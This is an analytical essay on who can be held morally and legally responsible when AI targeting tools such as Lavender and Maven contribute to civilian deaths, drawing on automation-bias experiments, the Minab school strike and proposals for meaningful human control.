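At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress much the same thing, that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts. None appeared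 on behalf of the Pentagon, so the hearing is better evidence of what outside experts believe than of how American analysts work.

Two months earlier, three members of the House had introduced a bill to ensure that humans make the final decision when the American military uses lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Such a rule settles who decides, but if Kozlovski is right, what that person knows and whether they could have decided differently matter just as much.

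### Whether the analysts understood the system

A post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog argues that the black-box problem makes it impossible for humans to properly understand how AI systems of this kind reach decisions, and treats this as a challenge to the law of war as a whole. Kozlovski adds that even the designers may be unable to explain why a given input produces a given output, which might mean that no one involved is morally responsible.

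Tracing seems to require that an analyst know when the software is likely to be wrong, which people it tends to be wrong about, and what will happen to them if everyone acts on its output. Requiring the analyst to explain how the software works sets the standard too high. A dog handler at an airport cannot explain how the dog detects explosives, but can know that it also reacts to certain foods, tires after half an hour and performs badly in the rain.

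By this standard, some of Abraham's sources understood a good deal. B. knew that a lower threshold filled the list with police officers and civil defence staff, and that militants sometimes gave their phones to relatives. Another source, whom Kozlovski quotes, saw that the label "operative" was vague and asked whether it covered a man who helped Hamas without being paid, or one who had left it. These are faults a responsible user ought to know about. But the officers were speaking months later and may have worked some of this out afterwards. People who agree to talk to a journalist are also likely to have thought harder about the system than their colleagues.

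A defender of the army could say that analysts needed to know only the error rate, and did know it. One source told Abraham that mistakes "were treated statistically". An officer who wasn't sure about a particular man still knew that the list was good enough overall, and went ahead.

That is a strong reply about blame. An analyst who approves 50 names a day and believes that one in ten is wrong should expect to approve about five wrong names a day. The analyst may not know which names are wrong, but cannot later claim to be surprised that some were.

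It works less well for tracing, because the rate came from one sample and probably changed whenever a unit moved the threshold. An analyst who still assumed a rate of one in ten after the threshold had dropped did not understand what the system was doing that day. B. apparently understood it, at least in outline, but it is not known how many of his colleagues did.

Tracing also requires people to recognise that they are responsible for the outcome. Kozlovski cites the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who argues that automation bias "removes the human sense of responsibility for computer-produced outcomes". The officer who said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" seems to describe that state of mind. Such officers later went to a journalist, which suggests that some of them did eventually feel responsible, but months too late to stop a strike.

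Analysts don't always escape blame by not feeling responsible. An analyst who decides to stop thinking about what the names mean may be to blame for that decision, as a drunk driver is to blame for drinking. But tracing is a test of the whole arrangement, which can fail even if several of the people in it deserve punishment.

### Time and access to the evidence

The 20 seconds spent on each name are the weakest part of the argument, although they have attracted most of the attention. Responsibility can trace back to what someone did before the decision, as it does with airline pilots who defer to a collision-avoidance system. The time needed to understand a system doesn't have to be spent on each name. An analyst who had spent a month studying Lavender's mistakes would bring that understanding to every quick decision.

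Preparation of this sort helps only if the analyst can recognise a doubtful case and stop to look into it, which requires evidence about the particular man. Abraham's sources said the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone, which is different from forbidding them to look. The outcome traces more easily to an analyst who could have opened the file and didn't than to one who had no file to open. The published accounts do not make clear which situation was usual.

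But workload narrows the difference. At 20 minutes a file, an analyst can read 24 files in an eight-hour shift. An analyst with 50 names to clear in that shift can properly examine fewer than half, and has to choose which ones before knowing which are doubtful.

Opening the file may not help the analyst much, because a high rating might rest on hundreds of small correlations, none of which would persuade anybody on its own. Kozlovski's point about opacity is strongest here, since an analyst who cannot see why the software rated a man highly has nothing specific to dispute.

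But an analyst can reject a target without knowing how the software calculated the rating. An informant's report that the man left the organisation two years ago would be enough. The army's earlier rule reportedly provided this kind of evidence by requiring two pieces of human intelligence to back each prediction. When the army relaxed the rule at the start of the war, analysts lost much of their independent basis for disagreeing with the software, just as the list was growing.

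### Freedom to refuse

Defenders of the army can also point out that analysts were able to reject targets, but the sources suggest that this was true when the target was a woman and doubtful otherwise. Kozlovski quotes Abraham as writing that if Lavender marked a man as a militant, analysts were "essentially asked to treat that as an order".

Even a formal power to refuse can be hard to use. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), observes that operators may not override a system's output because they fear the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge software that handles complex data. The paper is mostly about welfare claims, medicine and policing, but the same incentive is easy to recognise in military targeting. Analysts risk more personal blame for rejecting a man who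 then kills soldiers than for approving a civilian, because in approving they followed the same procedure as everybody else.

In Gaza, wrong approvals also seldom came to light because, by officers' accounts, the army rarely tried to count the dead. If people almost never hear about their wrong approvals but might hear about their wrong refusals, most will learn to approve.

The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for cases in which a human formally decides but in practice accepts the output because a machine produced it. It advises organisations whose operators rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is running by itself and to supervise it accordingly.

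Mimran's statement that lawyers and commanders sometimes sent targets back is evidence of refusals at a later step, but it doesn't show that the analysts could refuse too. Soldiers have a legal duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order, but that duty is of little use to someone who sees only a man's name and a high rating, because neither makes the order look unlawful. An officer who knew from experience that the list contained many civilians could have refused to work from it at all. The law occasionally requires this, though it is a lot to ask of a junior officer in wartime.

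Rejection rates would help show how free the analysts were. In the example above, 10 per cent of the names on the list are wrong, and a check that removed only women would reject 0.5 per cent of the list. If a unit's records showed that it rejected 8 or 10 per cent, and that most of the rejected names were wrongly listed, its analysts were doing more than approving names automatically. No such figures have become public.

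### Targets that need little checking

A short review is sometimes enough. When Israel decided to kill Ayman Nofal, the Hamas brigade commander, the final analyst did not need 20 minutes to establish that Nofal was a fighter, because other analysts had done that work over many years. The final analyst only had to confirm that the file was about the right man. The outcome can be traced to the people who built the file, or to the final analyst if he or she knew how they had built it.

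This describes the targets for which the army least needed Lavender. It used the software to find junior members, and for most of them there was no earlier work that a quick review could confirm. A thick file can also be out of date, as at Minab, where each revalidation made the school's entry look better documented, apparently without adding any evidence.

A more interesting version of this defence is that the army didn't adopt the list blindly, since intelligence staff first checked a sample by hand. A factory inspector does something similar by testing a few items from a batch and passing the rest. It would be silly to say the inspector takes no responsibility for the untested items or doesn't understand the process.

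The comparison fails in two ways. An inspector samples again when the machine's settings change, but nobody has reported that the army drew a new sample each time it moved the threshold. An inspector can also accept a batch of bolts as a whole, but the law requires feasible steps to verify each target, and knowing that 90 per cent of the names are right does not verify any one of them.

If Abraham's sources are accurate, the approvals they describe mostly fail tracing, mainly because the analysts lacked independent evidence and had little freedom to refuse. The 20 seconds matter chiefly because they made both problems worse. An officer like B. comes closest to satisfying tracing because he seems to have understood the system's faults, but it is unclear whether he could do much about them. If the military is right that analysts examined each target independently and could reject it, many of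 them could satisfy tracing, but the philosophical argument cannot establish which account is accurate.

### Experiments on deference to machines

More time, better files and permission to refuse would help analysts only if they were willing to disagree with the software. Psychologists have begun to test this willingness with simulated decisions to kill.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told volunteers that they were controlling an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a volunteer saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked by a symbol as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to say from memory which it had been. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer answered again, then decided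 whether to fire a missile.

The robot had introduced itself as fallible and said that the final choice belonged to the human. The volunteers didn't know that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right. The researchers never told them how well they or the robot were doing.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
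| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer and became more confident in it. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the condition closest to a targeting screen, some volunteers in the second experiment saw the machine's opinion only in a text box, and they still changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements.

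People used some judgment. They deferred to the robot less often when they had been confident in their initial judgment, when that judgment had been right, and when the robot recommended reclassifying civilians as enemies. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred more often, which suggests they thought it was competent rather than merely obeying it.

The participants' behaviour was reasonable given what they knew. On average, they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time, following it would have greatly improved their results. Holbrook and colleagues therefore show that people who are unsure and get no feedback will follow bad advice about as readily as they would presumably follow good advice. This is a narrower finding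 than a universal tendency to defer to machines. Analysts who never learn whom a strike killed are in a similar position to the participants.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national-security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms, those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If analysts resemble the public in this respect, a short course on how the software works could make them trust it more.

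### Professionals and cadets

The EDPS describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Radiologists are a better comparison for analysts than volunteers remembering symbols, because they were doing their own job with the evidence in front of them, and members of the public may be more easily swayed than trained staff.

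In the most relevant recent study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in a realistic command-and-control simulation. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, which would kill about six million people, to sacrificing the civilians to save the soldiers, which would kill about four million. The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, and a third time after it recommended the opposite, protecting the civilians.

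After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 participants changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same with the robot (20 of 41) as with the human (10 of 21), although a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points could easily go undetected in groups this small. Of the 30 who changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended up back at their original answer.

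Every cadet received advice, so the study can't show how many would have changed their minds just because they were asked again. The cadets were also given the facts and had to weigh moral priorities, which is closer to a commander's proportionality decision than to an analyst's check of a name. But the study does suggest that an adviser can still sway officers who have worked alongside it for months. The human adviser was about as persuasive as the machine, so part of what people call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a trusted colleague. An analyst might have approved a handwritten list from a respected officer just as quickly.

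Tossell and colleagues also asked the cadets to explain their decisions. The cadets mentioned outcomes, duties to protect people, trust in their teammate and their own values. Someone can evidently be influenced by advice and still give reasons for the decision and treat it as their own, so deference alone doesn't show that tracing has failed.

### From the laboratory to the targeting room

None of these experiments reproduces an analyst's work, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. Some of the differences may make real analysts easier to mislead than the volunteers, but others should make them harder to mislead. Analysts have training and sometimes a file to consult, and they can learn over months how the software tends to behave, whereas a volunteer glimpsed a picture for less than a second.

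Other features of the job probably make deference worse. The volunteers and cadets formed a view before they heard any advice, so they had an opinion to defend. An analyst working from Lavender's list saw the rating first. The analysts were also tired, and some were grieving and angry. Superiors wanted more targets, and refusing a target took more effort than approving one. Long use of the system may also weaken an analyst's ability to disagree, a danger that Just Security calls "de-skilling".

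The percentages should therefore not be applied to Gaza or Iran. A 58 per cent reversal rate does not show that Israeli analysts approved 58 per cent of Lavender's mistakes. But the radiologists were attentive professionals with the final say, so the experiments do give reason to doubt the excuse that such a person will catch bad recommendations as a matter of course.

None of the experiments tested whether people understood a targeting system or felt answerable for a death, which is what tracing is about. An army could find out much more by testing its own staff. Airport security managers test X-ray operators by projecting images of fake weapons onto their screens and recording how many they notice. In a training exercise, a targeting unit could add invented civilians to its analysts' lists and give some analysts 20 seconds and others 20 minutes with a full file. It could then ask each analyst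 what the software tends to get wrong and who would be to blame for a mistaken strike.

If analysts with 20 minutes rejected most of the invented names and could answer those questions, time pressure would be the main problem, and an army could fix it by hiring more people or attacking fewer targets. If they still approved the names, longer reviews would not be enough, and an army that claimed meaningful human control would have to show that someone else in the pipeline satisfied tracing.

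## Commanders, database keepers and developers as the people a strike is traced to

The tracing condition requires only one suitable person anywhere in the recommendation pipeline. If the analysts who approved Lavender's names did not qualify, a general or an engineer still might, depending on what that person knew about how the system would behave, what they had the power to change, and whether they regarded the resulting deaths as their own responsibility.

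### The commander who approves the strike

Commanders have the final say over a strike, as Andersin notes, but they understand some strikes much better than others. In late 2023 Israeli intelligence could not find Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, and used an experimental AI tool to estimate his location from intercepted calls. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) reports that commanders approved an attack despite warnings within the military that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The attack killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. If the warnings reached the commanders, and they knew that the tool gave only an estimate, the deaths are fairly easy to trace to them.

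A commander who approves dozens of houses a day as targets, each belonging to a junior militant, has less information for judging each one. Every file summarises other people's work, and the commander may not know which checks those people skipped.

At Minab, by CNN's account, senior commanders knew that their information was old. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarised CNN's report in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026). According to this summary, both the old target database and its planned replacement showed that staff had to update records on Iranian targets before using them. Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Staff were short of time, so they first updated records on missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened American forces. Many lower-priority sites still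 had old records when the bombing began.

Updating the records on launchers first was sensible, but it doesn't explain why the military attacked other sites before anyone had updated theirs, since buildings don't move. Reed (2026), in *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*, quotes Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers, who called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable". The officers who made that decision knew they were relying on old records and could have held back the unchecked sites. That knowledge and control are much of what tracing requires, but the officers also needed some idea of how often such records were wrong, and nobody has reported what they knew about that. The officer who approved the strike on the school may have been someone else, who never saw the warnings.

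It is also unclear whether any of them felt responsible. One of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days how the mistake happened". In May, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, asked the head of Central Command why the United States had still not accepted responsibility. An officer who feels responsible may stay silent in public on legal advice. Tracing depends on whether the officer recognised that responsibility before the strike, when it could have led to another check.

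### The officer who sets the cut-off and the review rule

If Abraham's sources are right, somebody in the Israeli army decided that Lavender's list was good enough to use and that analysts did not have to study the evidence behind each name. That officer may be a better person to trace the strikes to than anyone who handled them individually.

Suppose a commander knew that a check had found 10 per cent of the names to be wrong, and expected analysts to approve 1,000 names with almost no further review. He should have expected about 100 mistakes. He had staff who could explain the software and more than 20 seconds to decide. He could have raised the cut-off, required a second source for each name or told analysts to read the files.

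He could also be almost certain that some names would be wrong. If each name independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that even a batch of 50 contains no mistakes is 0.9^50, or about one in 200.

Still, he did not know that the man in a particular flat was a clerk, and knowing a rate is different from knowing about a particular case. A transport minister who raises a speed limit can predict that more people will die, but we would not normally say that she killed a cyclist whom a careless driver hit.

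Tracing requires only that a person understand what effects the system may have, not that they foresee each victim. The officer did understand those effects. The minister is also answerable for the speed limit, even if the driver is answerable for the crash. Her position differs from the officer's because drivers are not trying to hit anyone, whereas an approved name leads to a deliberate attack.

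The objection does limit which deaths we can trace to the review rule. If an ordinary review would have found a report that the clerk had never fought, we can trace his death to the decision to drop that review. But if several informants had lied about him and a careful analyst would also have approved the strike, the rule made no difference. An investigator could test this by giving the original file to an experienced analyst who does not know what happened.

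The officer's knowledge may also be out of date if units such as B.'s lowered the threshold without telling him. In that case, mistakes among the added names are better traced to whoever lowered it.

There is little evidence about whether the senior officer regarded those mistakes as his own. The military denies having approved the list in this way, so it can hardly show that he accepted responsibility for the order. If he did give the order, he probably had the knowledge and power that tracing requires.

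### The office that maintains the database

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the American target database, had good reason to know that corrections could get lost. The Decoder reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one. The agency's leaders could have asked for money to connect them, or had staff copy important notes by hand.

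The warnings attached to the records are a reason to blame the agency less, just as someone who labels a bottle "do not drink" is less to blame when another person drinks from it. But if Xinhua's summary is accurate, the warning applied to records on Iranian targets in general. Commanders had reason to check every record, but no reason to worry about one building in Minab more than the next. People who see the same alert on most of their files may also stop noticing it.

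The agency and the commanders could each believe that the other was responsible for the final check. The agency could cite American doctrine, which requires commanders to distinguish military from civilian sites, while commanders could say that they relied on the government's official record and that formal vetting of the intelligence was optional. When Bloomberg asked the agency about the database's flaws, a spokesperson did not address them directly and instead described the assigned analysts' work as thorough.

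The length of time involved makes it harder to trace the strike to one person. The school had separated from the base by 2016, the analyst wrote the note in 2019, and the strike came in 2026. Managers change jobs in that time, and each can say that the problem began before they arrived or became serious after they left. That excuse fails for a manager who read the 2020 findings, understood that a missing update could lead to an attack on a civilian building, and had the means to reduce the danger. Such a manager could meet the tracing condition even if they had never heard of Minab.

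### Developers and suppliers

Military programmers can be closely involved in a war. *The alibi of AI* (Downey, 2025) quotes Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200, who said that during the Gaza war of May 2021 his platforms went "crazy with a lot of edge cases" (unusual cases at the limits of what the software could handle) and his staff updated the systems 150 times in ten days. People who change a system 15 times a day see many of its mistakes and can do something about them, and Yoav's staff probably understood their systems better than most commanders did.

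Engineers might not have known how others used the system. An engineer who believes that analysts spend an hour on each result has less reason to worry about false matches than one who knows they spend 20 seconds. Engineers can also come to see themselves as responsible for accuracy but not for deaths. If Lavender's training data included civil defence workers, the people who put them there decided who would look like a militant to the system, whether or not they thought of it that way.

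An outside company usually knows less about individual strikes. The wrong label on the Minab school was in the Pentagon's records, and no public evidence shows that Palantir or Anthropic, whose software Maven uses, knew about it. Companies are still answerable for their designs, including how clearly a screen shows a record's age, and for what they tell customers about errors.

Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are old, and they measure how well Maven recognises objects, not whether it notices that a record is out of date. But they show that officials who expanded the use of Maven could have known that it made many mistakes.

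### Knowledge divided between offices

At Minab, as far as public reports show, no single person had all the relevant information:

| | Knew, or could easily have known | Apparently did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the 2019 note | The site had changed | The note would not reach the target database |
| Managers of the database | Records were old and some systems had no link to it | This building was now a school |
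| Senior commanders | Records on Iranian targets needed checking | Which sites had changed |
| Software supplier | How Maven used the records | This record was wrong |

Together, these people knew enough to prevent the strike. Tracing would be much easier to satisfy if we could add their knowledge together, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example of a partly self-driving car suggests that we can't. Tracing fails in that case even though the manufacturer has the knowledge and the drivers accept responsibility. Similarly, a fact known only in one office doesn't give people in another office a reason to stop the strike.

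If the people listed in the table had shared what they knew with each other, at least one of them would have learned enough to object. That person alone could then have satisfied the tracing condition, so there would have been no need to combine several people's knowledge.

We hold surgical teams responsible for their patients even though the surgeon does not know everything the anaesthetist knows. But a good surgeon knows what the anaesthetist is monitoring, which problems to ask about and when to stop. Likewise, a senior officer could satisfy tracing without knowing every record or line of code, but would need to understand how the offices depend on one another and where a correction is likely to get lost. Someone who understands this and lets the arrangement continue is responsible for how the work is divided.

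Another proposal is to hold the organisation responsible. Devitt (2022), a researcher at the University of Queensland, draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford. Crawford argues that military organisations are moral agents because their rules, procedures and training regularly lead to civilian deaths that officials then describe as accidents. Devitt accepts this as a premise but acknowledges the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. An organisation can pay compensation and change its rules, but tracing still requires a person to notice the doubt and act on it.

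Philosophers and lawyers call the wider difficulty "the problem of many hands". Scharf and Bazzy describe the worry that when so many people contribute, none contributes enough to deserve blame. This worry is more convincing for harms such as air pollution, where one driver staying at home makes almost no difference, than for a targeting pipeline, where one person can often prevent the harm. If the database manager, a reviewer or the commander had acted on the doubt about Minab, that person might have saved the school, even if the others had failed to act.

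Extra checks can make people less careful. Suppose four people review a target and each catches half of all mistakes. If they work independently, about 6 per cent get through. If each relaxes because three others are looking, and catches a tenth, about 66 per cent get through. All four may feel that they did a small part of a shared job.

### The argument that there is no responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when nobody meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility for a harm, although it seems somebody should. Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer argue in *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that software such as Lavender does not create such a gap under the law of war.

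Wiese and Langer start from the principle that the law applies however an army reaches its decisions, and they identify three groups with duties. Programmers must choose suitable training data and build in safeguards. Commanders must supervise how their forces use the software and make sure that operators follow the law. Operators must do everything feasible to verify each target. On the reported facts, each group may have failed in its duties, because the training data included civil defence workers, commanders approved the list wholesale and operators spent seconds on each name.

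Wiese and Langer argue that a decision to give up control may itself break the law, even if a commander objects that nobody can control software nobody understands. This is their best argument, because without it people could escape responsibility by handing over more and more of the work. The state is also responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, even if no court can identify a guilty officer.

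Wiese and Langer's argument shows that somebody has a duty at every stage, but not that somebody has broken one whenever civilians die. Each person might act reasonably on the information available, and several small errors might still combine into a terrible one. Wiese and Langer could call that a tragic accident for which nobody is to blame. That would be fair if the army had tried to find out how its parts worked together. If it had not tried, that failure looks like the kind of choice they have in mind.

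State responsibility also leaves the tracing question open, because a government can be liable for a strike that no individual in its service properly understood. Verfassungsblog's claim that the state remains liable is therefore compatible with Kozlovski's worry that nobody involved may be morally responsible. The two disagree more directly about individuals, where the reported facts give Wiese and Langer some support. A person who approved an unreliable list, or ignored a warning about old records, made a decision that we can examine without knowing how the software works internally.

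Criminal guilt is harder to establish, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge. An officer who attacks a school but sincerely believes it is a naval building does not intend to attack a school. Scharf and Bazzy say the issue is whether relying on the faulty intelligence was a reasonable mistake of fact. The officer who approved the Minab strike might escape conviction even if the United States broke the law by failing to take feasible precautions.

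### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

Scharf and Bazzy, of Case Western Reserve University's law school, think that AI has created an accountability gap that courts can close by adapting existing rules. One of these is command responsibility, under which a commander who knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish them.

Scharf and Bazzy propose treating targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander traditionally has to train subordinates, step in to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean testing it and correcting its errors and biases, and stepping in would mean monitoring it and stopping it when necessary. Since nobody can usefully punish a program, discipline would fall on the people responsible for it. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators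 as commanders in practice, because these people influence which targets the software selects.

The main attraction of command responsibility is its "should have known" standard. If the law punishes only people who knew about a danger, officers and engineers have a reason not to ask about it. Command responsibility includes a duty to seek reasonably available information, so a general could not defend himself by saying he never asked for Lavender's error rate.

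Extending command responsibility to AI targeting software would be legally difficult. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and Scharf and Bazzy accept that software has no intentions, so it cannot commit one. If the analyst who relied on it was honestly mistaken, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The doctrine also requires effective control over subordinates, including the ability to prevent or punish their crimes. A procurement officer who bought a program two years ago, or a supplier with no access to the classified network, lacks that control. Judges may be reluctant to stretch criminal law this far by analogy.

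Their other proposal uses the rules on accessories, people who help others commit crimes. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had helped supply weapons to the fighters who carried out the killings, aware of the crimes they were likely to commit. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly contribute to dangerous targeting software could similarly be accessories, with the software as a "digital co-perpetrator".

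The comparison with Katanga is weakest on purpose and knowledge, which matter most. Katanga helped people who shared a criminal purpose, whereas a program has no purpose of its own. The court's statute also defines knowledge of a consequence as awareness that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which normally means more than knowing about a risk. Large lists could help a prosecutor meet this standard, because someone who adopts 1,000 names with a 10 per cent error rate can be almost certain that some are civilians. But the law allows honest mistakes after feasible checks, so the prosecutor would still need to show that the army had dropped checks it could have made. Whether the army did so also determines whether a death can be traced morally to the officer who wrote the review rule.

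Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault, as a poor fit for such serious crimes. Under their own standard, a person can still be legally responsible for strikes that cannot be traced to him. For example, a court could convict a general who did not know that the list was unreliable but should have. The conviction may be just, and it may lead the next general to ask whether the list is reliable. But it also confirms that this general did not understand the system when he used it, so unless someone else did, the strikes failed tracing despite the conviction.

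### AI as an alibi

Downey, who teaches at Birmingham City University, is less confident than Wiese and Langer that the law will hold anyone responsible. He argues that AI gives armies an alibi because the software seems objective, so people can present a wrongful killing as a technical miscalculation and avoid the question of what they intended. He also argues that having a human in the loop lets an army deny that it has automated killing, even if that person's review is a formality.

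Rather than blame AI, armies have so far more often pointed to the human, as the Israeli military did over Gaza and Hegseth did in the Senate. After Minab, some critics of the government gave AI a larger role than the evidence supports. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, has a headline that fits the excuse that AI was to blame, but the causes listed in its text all trace to human decisions.

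Armed forces also avoided blame before they had such software. The New York Times obtained the American military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the Middle East since 2014. In one 2015 case in Ramadi, Iraq, forces attacked a building after seeing a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. The object was a child, who died in the strike. Neither that case nor the other failures the newspaper described alongside it led to a finding of wrongdoing. AI may give militaries a new excuse, but those that control the investigations into their own strikes may avoid blame without it.

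### How blame reaches the analyst

Devitt fears that when the public demands a culprit, the operator will take the blame. Writers on automation call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt also uses the term "cooked apples" for good people whose organisation has put them in a position where they cannot make good decisions. Meanwhile, the people who built, bought and maintained the system may face few consequences.

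Records make it likely that a strike will be traced to the analyst who approved the target rather than to the people who made earlier decisions. Suppose a log shows that software recommended a man at 14:02:10 and that a named analyst approved him at 14:02:30. That entry connects the analyst directly to the man's death. The order to review names quickly was probably a general instruction given weeks earlier, and the training data may have been chosen months before that. An investigator who works backwards from the strike reaches the analyst first, and may find that the earlier decisions are classified.

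The analyst may also have failed in a way that superiors should have expected. Downey describes experiments in the 1940s by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied how long radar operators could keep watch. His volunteers watched a clock hand for occasional irregular movements and missed more of them as time went on. An officer who makes analysts watch a screen for hours and relies on them to catch rare mistakes is depending on sustained attention, which psychologists have known to be unreliable since the Second World War.

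Devitt holds that people are blameworthy only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. Not understanding is no excuse for someone who avoided finding out. By this test, an analyst who had no file to read and no real power to refuse would largely escape blame, but a commander who set aside warnings would not.

It isn't known whether blame for Minab will fall on junior staff. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators would interview everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. Cohen's sources say that Central Command then gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews, and that as of early July nobody had ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review. An American official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. The official added that the inquiry's report needed more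 work because the failures went back years and involved several layers. President Trump said he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

If the causes are layered, punishing the last person to approve the file would leave most of them in place. Scharf and Bazzy make the same point about Gaza, arguing that holding only the analysts accountable would not correct the military's procedures. Some analysts may still deserve blame, particularly any who knew that a list contained many civilians and kept approving it. But if the army dismissed one of them and kept the rule, the next analyst would still have only 20 seconds to review each target.

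## What a recommendation pipeline would need to meet both conditions

An army that wants control over its targeting software has to write a better review rule that somebody can check. Two honest inspectors in the same targeting room could disagree about whether the system responds to moral reasons, but they would probably agree about whether it let through records more than a year old.

### Four properties and nine principles

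Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties for any system in which people and AI work together. They consider each property necessary but do not claim that the four are sufficient, and they do not specify how much of each a system needs. They developed the list through structured brainstorming and illustrated it with self-driving cars and hiring software, so applying it to targeting requires some extrapolation.

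One property is an explicit "moral operational design domain", meaning the limits on where a system ought to operate. For a pipeline, this would be a written list of the targets, places and times for which the software may make recommendations, with a technical block on everything else, much as geofencing keeps a drone out of forbidden airspace. People should decide on the exceptions. They may also decide that some decisions should not involve software at all. An army could, for example, decide not to use it to rate individuals.

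People and software also need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In the hiring example, applicants and employers may mean different things by "competence", and the program may use a third definition. Officers using Lavender had the same problem with "operative". A pipeline would need one written definition of such a term for the training data, the screen and the legal advice. Its users would also need to know that a rating of 90 does not mean a 90 per cent chance unless testing has shown that it does.

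Under the third property, nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, nor their authority exceed their ability, which includes information and time as well as skill. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say over hiring but only approves the software's choices. An analyst with a formal veto and 20 seconds for each name is in the same position. The army could give the analyst more time and evidence, or stop presenting the analyst as the safeguard.

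Under the last property, whoever makes a morally important decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and an investigator should later be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions behind it. This goes beyond the original tracing condition, which requires that a suitable person exist but not that records lead to them. Without such records, outsiders can hardly check whether there is a responsible person.

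*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), by the Delft transport researcher Calvert, draws nine principles from work on weapons, vehicles and healthcare. They include tracking and tracing, and several others overlap with the four properties. The principle of updating, a useful addition for targeting, is that control should improve over time through users' experience and through deliberate changes by designers and regulators. Users can learn from experience only if they find out what happened, which analysts in Gaza reportedly seldom did.

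Calvert also adds redundancy (a back-up for when a safeguard fails), which earlier theory left out. The framework mostly describes who can influence a system, from the operator outwards to designers, regulators and society. Calvert admits that tracking is harder than tracing to fit into this framework, because someone has to define the relevant human reasons for each application. For targeting, the ways real pipelines have failed are the best guide to what tracking requires.

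### Measures for tracking

Every record should show where its information came from and the date of the newest evidence a person examined to verify it. Staff reportedly revalidated the Minab school's entry several times, so showing the date of the latest review would have made an outdated record look current. Naming the source would also show reviewers when three entries all come from the same informant.

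Showing the date is probably not enough, since commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike. The software should also refuse to pass on a record past a set age until someone attaches newer evidence. The right age depends on how quickly that kind of record goes wrong:

chance that a record is out of date = 1 − (1 − r)^t

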